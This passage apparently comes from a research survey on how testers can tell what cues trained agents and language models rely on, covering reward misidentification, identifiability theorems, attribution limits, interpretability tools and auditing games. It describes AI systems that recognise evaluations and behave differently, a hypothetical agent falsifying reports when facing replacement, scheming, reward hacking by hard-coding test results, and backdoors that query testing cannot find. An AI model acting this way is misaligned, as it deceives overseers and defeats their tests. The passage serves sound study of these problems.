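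where r is the total score of a run and σ is the logistic function. A policy then trains on r in place of a true reward. The reward model can pick up a spurious cue just as a cloned driver can, and the policy will inherit it.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward in each task and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons, so the comparisons contained no human error. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from comparisons and another on the true reward.

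| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the reward model should have learned that the spoon ought to be close to the mouth. In most training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where "farther towards the back of the head is better" and "closer to the mouth is better" give nearly the same ranking. The network learned something like the first rule, and the robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement had been weakly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

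Accuracy on held-out data was high despite the problem, as it was for de Haan and colleagues' clones, because that data came from the same kinds of runs as the training data. The policy then worsens the problem by seeking out whatever the reward model overrates, which takes it into situations the comparisons never covered.

Tien and colleagues also changed the reward model's inputs. Removing inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model was misusing a relevant input, the position of the spoon. When they removed the position of the food from the reward model's inputs, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward without the food's position as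 an input succeeded in 99 per cent of runs, so an input can be unnecessary for performing a task but necessary for learning its reward.

Language models trained on human preferences have the same weakness. Çağatan and Zhao note that these models often learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, producing incoherent or undesirable text that scores highly. They add that similar behaviour occurs with methods such as DPO, which train on the preferences without a separate reward model.

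Testing only the finished policy cannot show whether its wrong cue came from the reward or from the policy's own learning. For the feeding robot, Tien and colleagues settled this by using the reward model to score the policy trained on it and a policy that fed people properly. The first scored 277 and the second 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129. The robot's wrong cue therefore came from the reward model. In CoinRun the reward was correct throughout, so the agent's tendency to run past the coin came from its own learning.

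## What behaviour alone can and cannot identify

Tien and colleagues could trace the feeding robot's mistake to its reward model because they could run that model. Often a tester has only the policy's inputs and outputs. Researchers have proved several discouraging results about what anyone can learn from these, and some encouraging ones. Each theorem rests on assumptions that a particular test may not meet.

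### Agreement on the tested inputs

Two policies can agree on every input a tester has tried and differ on the next one. *n* on-off cues have 2ⁿ combinations. If a policy chooses one of two actions for each combination, and the tester has tried *k* of them, 2^(2ⁿ − k) rules still fit the results.

| On-off cues | Combinations | Time to try them all at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
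| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions based on ten on/off cues, and a tester tries 1,000 of the 1,024 possible combinations. The 24 untried combinations leave 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, that fit the results. Even one untried combination would leave two rules. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's success on its training levels did not show what it would do once the coin moved.

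A tester can learn more by making assumptions about the situations or the policy. If the tests are a random sample of the situations that matter, a long run without an error gives an upper limit on the error rate, as in the shutdown tests, but only for situations of the sampled kind. Alternatively, the tester can assume that the policy adds up the effects of single cues and pairs of cues. With 20 cues, the tester then has to estimate 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 numbers instead of about a million separate responses. But a policy that reacts only when three particular cues occur together would violate this assumption, and the tester might never try that combination.

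### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Even a complete table of a policy's actions does not reveal its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, usually by assuming that the agent acts optimally. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 exactly which rewards fit a given policy in a known environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. A policy π is optimal for the reward R if and only if, for every action *a*,

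(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a gives them for action *a*. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the policy earns starting from each state. The condition therefore requires the policy's own action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

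Usually many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. Suppose a corridor has three places, A, B and C, in that order, and an agent always walks to C and stays there. If A is worth 0 and C is worth 1, then B can be worth anything from 0 to 1, because walking on to C is optimal in every case. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since any behaviour is then optimal.

Amin and Singh show that new environments can narrow the range. In the corridor, the experimenter could let the agent choose between staying at B permanently and entering a lottery that sends it permanently to A with probability α and to C otherwise. An agent that enters the lottery values B at no more than 1 − α. Each well-chosen lottery halves the remaining range, so ten of them determine the value of B to within about 0.001. For a world with *d* states, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states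 through pairwise choices, then runs lotteries for all the others in parallel. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error. About two dozen would be enough for 100 states and an error of 0.001.

This result assumes that the experimenter can build any environment, including one where the agent can cross the map in a single step. Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. In one of their examples, an agent walks to a place *x*, and an observer cannot tell whether it also values a place *y* on the way. In later mazes, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. If the agent stays wherever it arrives and discounts by 0.8 per step, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, as much as *x*.

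A more serious assumption for trained policies is that the agent acts optimally in each new environment. Under this assumption, a loss of skill looks like a preference. If a robot arm failed to reach an object only because the object was in an unfamiliar place, the method would assign the object a low value.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains whichever environments are chosen. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is optimal, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A reward of zero in every state also remains possible. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial.

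The ambiguity is larger if rewards can depend on moves as well as places. Suppose a robot on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches its dock. A second reward adds two points for each step that brings it closer to the dock, measured in squares and ignoring walls, and subtracts two for each step away. The robot then gains one point overall for a step closer and loses three for a step away. Both rewards rank the routes from a given square to the dock in the same order in every maze, although the second looks like a different goal, because the extra points on each route add up to twice the starting distance. This is potential-based shaping, and Wu and colleagues used the same cancellation to reward each step without shortening an agent's horizon.

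### Agents that may not be rational

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into a policy. An observer who knows the whole policy π has to find a pair (*p*, R) for which *p*(R) = π. If the planner is unrestricted, every reward belongs to some such pair.

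Three explanations of a warehouse robot that stops exactly when the lamp is on show how bad this gets:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the lamp rule whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for obeying the lamp rule, 0 for breaking it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for obeying the lamp rule, 0 for breaking it |

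The last robot has the goal of breaking the rule but always fails to do so. Observing behaviour in more environments cannot rule out this possibility, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not let us reject such explanations as contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it, and the three pairs above add almost nothing to that minimum. A sensible account of a person's goals and biases probably needs a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite goal. The argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined precisely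 what makes one reasonable, so it is less secure than the theorem that every reward fits.

These explanations make the same predictions about the current policy in situations the table covers, but their predictions differ if somebody improves the planner. A better planner with the second reward would keep obeying the lamp, while one with the third reward would start breaking the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour cannot supply. The developer of a trained agent has some evidence beyond its behaviour, because training favours policies that earn reward. This makes a systematically self-defeating planner implausible, but it does not establish which of several rewards the agent pursues.

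In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the language model gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. A bad move could come from a wrong belief about the maze, a wrong preference, or a failure to act on a correct belief and preference. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. An observer who saw only the moves could easily have concluded that the model had a wrong belief about the maze. The separate answers make that unlikely in these cases, but they do not show why the model chose the move.

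### What an attribution score leaves out

Attribution methods summarise a model's response to an input by giving each feature a score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

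With one feature, completeness alone shows the difficulty. Three invented controllers set a car's brake force from its speed, and the baseline is a speed of zero:

| Controller | Force at 0 km/h | At 40 | At 50 | At 60 | Score for speed at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At 50 km/h, a small rise in speed has no effect on A, makes B brake harder and makes C brake less. All three get the same score because it compares only their behaviour at 50 km/h and at 0 km/h, not at speeds close to 50.

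Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They ask whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to a feature affect the output at all. A test has two success rates, one for models that show the behaviour in question and one for models that show a specified alternative. For any test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method, the two guaranteed success rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

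The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the possible models include fairly simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still work on most real models. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about the larger objects that testers of agents usually care about.

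*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related failure for much simpler functions when the features in one group are correlated, as the lamp and bell were. It proposes scoring whole groups of features instead.

Directly querying the model escapes the theorem because the tester no longer has to infer the nearby behaviour from a score. Running the three controllers at 40 and 60 km/h settles the question. In general, suppose the output is zero if the model ignores a feature and reaches at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ if it does not. Suppose also that the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that *n* random queries can detect the dependence with probability

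1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

without ever raising a false alarm. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries give a 90 per cent chance. The cost rises exponentially when several features may act together. In their example with ten features, which could be ten pixels of a watermark, reaching 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. The tester also needs a value for L, and a policy that switches abruptly from one action to another may have no useful limit on how fast it changes.

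### A trigger that testing cannot find

Direct queries can also miss a behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

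They prove that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier. No efficient tester who lacks the key and can only query the classifiers can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that standard digital signatures are secure, as does much of internet security.

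Testing fails partly because there are too many possible triggers to try. If a trigger is one particular pattern of 128 bits, a tester who tried a billion patterns per second for a century would cover about one part in 10²⁰ of the possibilities. The theorem also rules out cleverer searches, and even a tester who has seen some triggered inputs cannot make a new one.

The result concerns a deliberate adversary and is not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers. For some simple learning algorithms, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that an efficient tester cannot detect even with the whole network and its training data. The user may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the user knows how small the triggering change is, but a trainer who expects the noise can design a trigger that still works.

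### What competent behaviour reveals

An observer can learn more from the behaviour of an agent that copes with many changes than from that of an agent that performs well in a single setting. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision under uncertainty and knows how its environment has changed. If the agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices.

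For example, a robot that cannot see an aisle must either stop or go. Stopping earns a reward of 0, while going earns 1 if the aisle is clear and −4 if a person is in it. If *p* is the probability that a person is in the aisle after somebody opens a gate, going earns 1 − 5*p* on average. If the robot stops, the observer learns only that *p* is at least 0.2.

Now the experimenter opens the gate with probability *q* and otherwise clears the aisle. The robot knows *q* but not which of the two happened. Going earns 1 − 5pq on average, so an ideal robot switches from going to stopping at q = 1/(5p). If it switches at q = 0.4, then *p* is 0.5. A similar series with the gate closed might give 0.05. Since the experimenter set the gate, the difference between the two values measures the gate's effect on whether people enter the aisle.

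Richens and Everitt prove that this works for almost all environments of the type they study, and that when the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent handles changes to every relevant variable. They also exclude cases where the agent's action affects its score by changing the environment, so their proof doesn't cover most of the rollouts in earlier sections. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

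A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), deals with agents that act over many steps. It varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed. Suppose pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability P. The tester asks an agent to choose between two goals for the next *n* pushes, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. As *r* rises from zero, an ideal agent switches from the second goal to the first at about the median number of openings. If the agent switches near *r* = 30 with 100 pushes, P is about 0.3.

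For an agent that can pursue goals with up to *n* successive parts, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.3 and n = 101, the limit is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. At n = 10,001, the weaker agent's limit falls to 0.009. Testing with long goals can therefore tell us a lot even about a mediocre agent. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

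The theorem requires a finite world that the agent observes completely, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it beyond that case. But the requirement for longer goals cannot be dropped. An agent that cares only about the immediate result can behave perfectly by knowing which action is best, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy reveals nothing about the actual probabilities.

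In these theorems the observer knows the goal and recovers the model of the world, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from a known world and recovers the goal. An observer who knows neither can often explain a strange action by either a strange goal or a mistaken belief. The recovered model shows only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan. It also does not show which input the policy relies on, since one robot could learn about the gate from a camera and an equally competent one from a sensor on the hinge.

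### When the agent recognises the test

The definition of reliance compares two situations that differ only in the signal X. A language-model agent may also respond to signs that somebody is testing it. If an edit to X also makes the scenario look more staged, it is a fat-hand intervention, because it changes the agent's suspicion as well as X.

Suppose that in real use an agent falsifies a report in 10 per cent of runs normally and in 30 per cent when it faces replacement. When it recognises a test, it does so in 2 per cent of runs either way. Adding the threat raises the share of runs in which it recognises the test from 10 to 70 per cent. The tester will then see

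- without the threat: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%
- with the threat: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2% = 10.4%

The threat's true effect is 20 points, but the test measures 1.2. The error can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse in a test if it treats the simulation as having no real consequences.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked several questions about where each came from. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. On an earlier benchmark (Needham and colleagues, 2025), models scored up to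 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

Which model wrote a transcript can also distort these measurements. Every model in one comparison rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The writing model's identity explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none. Rewriting up to the last nine messages with another model did not remove the effect. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore recommend comparing tests with real conversations from the same model family, and apply a statistical correction when the sources are mixed.

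The scores show whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated when asked. They don't show whether it considers this during a task, though some models clearly do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also recognise an evaluation without mentioning it.

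Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several studies. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' internal sense of being tested, and the effects differed in size and even direction between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that inserting or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. It mentions an outside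 evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Testers can at least measure how recognisable a scenario is as a test, with and without the edit. Equal recognition removes the bias in the example but still shrinks the measured effect. If the agent recognised half the runs of each version as tests, it would falsify the report in 6 per cent of runs without the threat and 16 per cent with it, a difference of 10 percentage points instead of 20. Højmark and colleagues implanted the relevant belief beforehand, which allows the test itself to be an ordinary request, though even an ordinary programming question can look like a benchmark.

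## Comparing input tests with evidence from inside the model

If an agent suspects it is being tested, that suspicion is part of its internal state, and a tester with access to the network can try to find it there. When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. The tester can read the activations, or overwrite them during a run and see whether the policy acts differently.

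### Reading and changing activations

The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from them, such as whether a lamp is on. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and people or language models label these features by what triggers them. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a free-text description of them.

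Steering and patching change the activations. To steer a model, a researcher picks a direction *v*, often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set, and adds it during the run:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength of the change. Patching replaces *h* with the activation from a different run.

A probe can perfectly read a signal that has no effect on the action. Suppose the warehouse robot's network contains two numbers, h₁ for the lamp and h₂ for the bell, and the robot stops whenever h₂ is 1. A probe can read the lamp from h₁ without error, but setting h₁ to 0 does not change the robot's action, while setting h₂ to 0 makes the robot go. The probe can also rely on a spurious cue. If its training data came from the robot's logs, in which lamp and bell always coincided, a probe trained to detect the lamp could be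 reading h₂ and still score 100 per cent.

Changing an activation tests its effect, but has the same problems as editing inputs. A large α can produce activations unlike any the network computes by itself, and adding a direction labelled "honesty" may also change several other things.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, combined an input edit with an activation edit. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Features in the model that detect harm seemed to interact with a refusal feature and draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

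Adding the sentence shows that the stated intent changes the answer, and steering shows that this effect depends largely on the refusal feature. Neither edit alone could have shown both. The result is preliminary, and it does not show what else steering against refusal does to the model.

### Inside a maze agent and a CoinRun agent

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network of their maze agent, which went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They found eleven channels that track the position of the cheese. By changing the activations in these channels, they could partly control where the agent went. The control was only partial because the network stores the same information in several places.

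Redundancy also limited an experiment on a different CoinRun agent from the one that ran past the coin. The researchers broke down the activity of a middle layer into features and found some that responded to particular objects, such as buzzsaws and enemies. They edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to one kind of object, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Version | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | Levels failed at a left-moving enemy |
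|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% |

The first three rows are good evidence that the researchers had labelled the features correctly, because each edit mostly caused the failures that its label predicted. In the last row, which is an input test, making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures at buzzsaws by 31.8 points. Editing the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws raised those failures by only 12.4 points, or 39 per cent as much. The agent must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found, which the weight edits alone could not have shown.

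This kind of analysis was hardest to do on the agents that generalised worst. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed 62 to 64 per cent of new levels, compared with 99 per cent for agents trained on 100,000. Two researchers rated how many of each agent's features made sense, and their ratings ranged from 4 to 53 per cent for the agents trained on 100 levels and from 70 to 96 per cent for those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, but if the pattern holds, an agent with narrow training is both more likely to have learned a spurious cue and harder to interpret.

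### Robots that encode a request and ignore it

LIBERO-CF showed that several robot policies still fetch the old object when the instruction changes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the new request gets lost inside the network. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", which also learn to predict what the camera will see. In scenes from LIBERO's Object suite, they asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. Between 86.5 and 98.3 per cent of attempts went towards the original object, and at most 13 per cent towards the requested one. On real robots, π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8 per cent of runs and the original task in 74.2 per cent.

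The researchers then trained probes on the two VLAs' activations at the positions of the instruction's words. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, so neither network had discarded the request. This evidence is fairly weak, because the instruction names the object, and a probe at those positions would fail only if the network had heavily distorted its input. A probe on the part of the network that computes the movement would better show whether the request reaches that part.

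A second tool, an "action lens", converts the activations of intermediate layers into movements as if they came from the final layer. Changing the instruction did change these intermediate movements. Random sentences generally changed them most, and naming another object in the scene changed them more than naming an absent one. But this measures only how far the predicted movement shifted, not whether it shifted towards the requested object.

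Jiang and colleagues also estimated the instruction's contribution to the robot's action by adding up what the action-generating part of the network takes from each input through attention. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO and about 1.7 per cent on another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. They conclude that the instruction contributes weakly.

Their own input tests suggest that this share is a poor measure of reliance. On RoboTwin, replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success from 72.8 to 48.9 per cent, a large effect for an input with a share of 1.7 per cent. On LIBERO, where the share hardly varied, the same replacement lowered success from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent in the Goal suite but only from 92.4 to 78.6 per cent in the Long suite. Part of each drop may occur because a random sentence is an unusual input, but that would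 not explain why the drop is so much larger in Goal.

Jiang and colleagues also found that training on robot demonstrations reorganised the model's activations. Instructions that named the same object had similar activations before this training, but afterwards the activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. This fits the robots' behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues say they have not established a causal mechanism. They could test for one by patching in the instruction's activations from the model before this training, or by amplifying the part that encodes the requested object, and checking whether the arm changes direction.

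### CHIVE and the misread function

In robots, researchers compared internal readings with a few input tests of their own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, made the comparison systematic. They built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and tests explanations for it by editing prompts. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times.
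2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects another 30 answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
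4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and low-scoring investigations drop out.

One investigation began with a user asking Gemma-3-27B to explain code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9.

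The agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone. The error rate then fell from 86.7 per cent to 3.3 per cent (1 of 30 answers). The standard error of this 83-point drop is about 7 points, so luck cannot explain it. Renaming a parameter changes neither what the function computes nor the correct answer. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so Gemma was apparently relying on names that suggest a range.

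Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because a language model wrote the agent's explanations and many are probably incomplete. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and as false if it was 15 or less, and they discard anything in between. The wide gap is sensible, because with 30 answers per version and rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of a difference is about 13 points. They also repeat the edits and keep only the claims that hold up, about 90 per cent.

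### Three reading tools that did not help

The researchers knew which of these claims were true, so they could use them to test tools that read activations. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones, over 1,294 claims about Gemma.

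| Predictor has access to | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. Another model, Claude Fable 5, searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, but this did not help either.

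The tools' output did affect the predictors' estimates. In one case, Gemma had called a streaming service's tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor decided that the default didn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorised association, and the predictor's estimate rose from 0.25 to 0.72.

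The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the researchers found an explicit statement of a causal link between them for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictor's estimate raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because the conversation had already supplied nearly all the information in them.

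This is good evidence against using these three tools to decide whether a proposed edit will matter, at least for behaviour of this kind. It does not show that internal access is useless. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. They also note that tracing circuits through the weights might reveal causal links that activations alone do not. The comparison did not include the J++ lens, a newer reading tool that brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, in *Circuits Updates*).

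The predictor also never had to think of an explanation, because somebody had already proposed the edit. Language models can sometimes suggest explanations without a reading tool. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Given only a description of the behaviour, two older Opus models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts in every case. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of reading tools, that the tools are good for suggesting explanations. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

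A model might also have information about itself that no outside reader could get. To test this, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. After equal training, both models predicted a given model's behaviour equally well. The training worked, but there was no sign that the models were using their own internal states to make predictions. An earlier study with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so the question remains open.

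### Looking for a planted trait

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden trait and another group tries to discover it. The investigators don't know which behaviour to explain, so most of the work is coming up with the right idea. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which three of four teams found the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking.

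The count of successful teams in this game, which people sometimes cite as evidence for the value of access to the model's internals, can support that conclusion only if the teams differed in nothing but that access. Access to training data is a confound, because a team that can search the data may, without reading any activations, find documents that describe the trait. With four teams, one failure could also be bad luck.

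*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the audit as often as needed. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the trait from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to admit to their trait. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

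| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, automated | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, automated | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the first words of the answer, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not automated | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, though an ordinary chat window would not offer them. In the automated versions, another model wrote a varied set of inputs and returned all the results at once. Without that help, the same tools were no better than chatting, so the gain came from the automation. The table therefore does not fairly compare outside access with inside access, because an investigator given as much help with steering or an activation oracle might also have done better.

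On models that had learned their trait from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools made the investigator slightly worse. Steering models towards honesty did harm overall because it often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

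One trait was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In the easier models trained on documents, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because it showed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and confirm the trait. With either of two automated input tools, the investigator found the trait in 15 of 16 runs, so the internal evidence was helpful but not necessary.

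Accurate evidence from inside the model did not always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. Some models had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which were close to the answer, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

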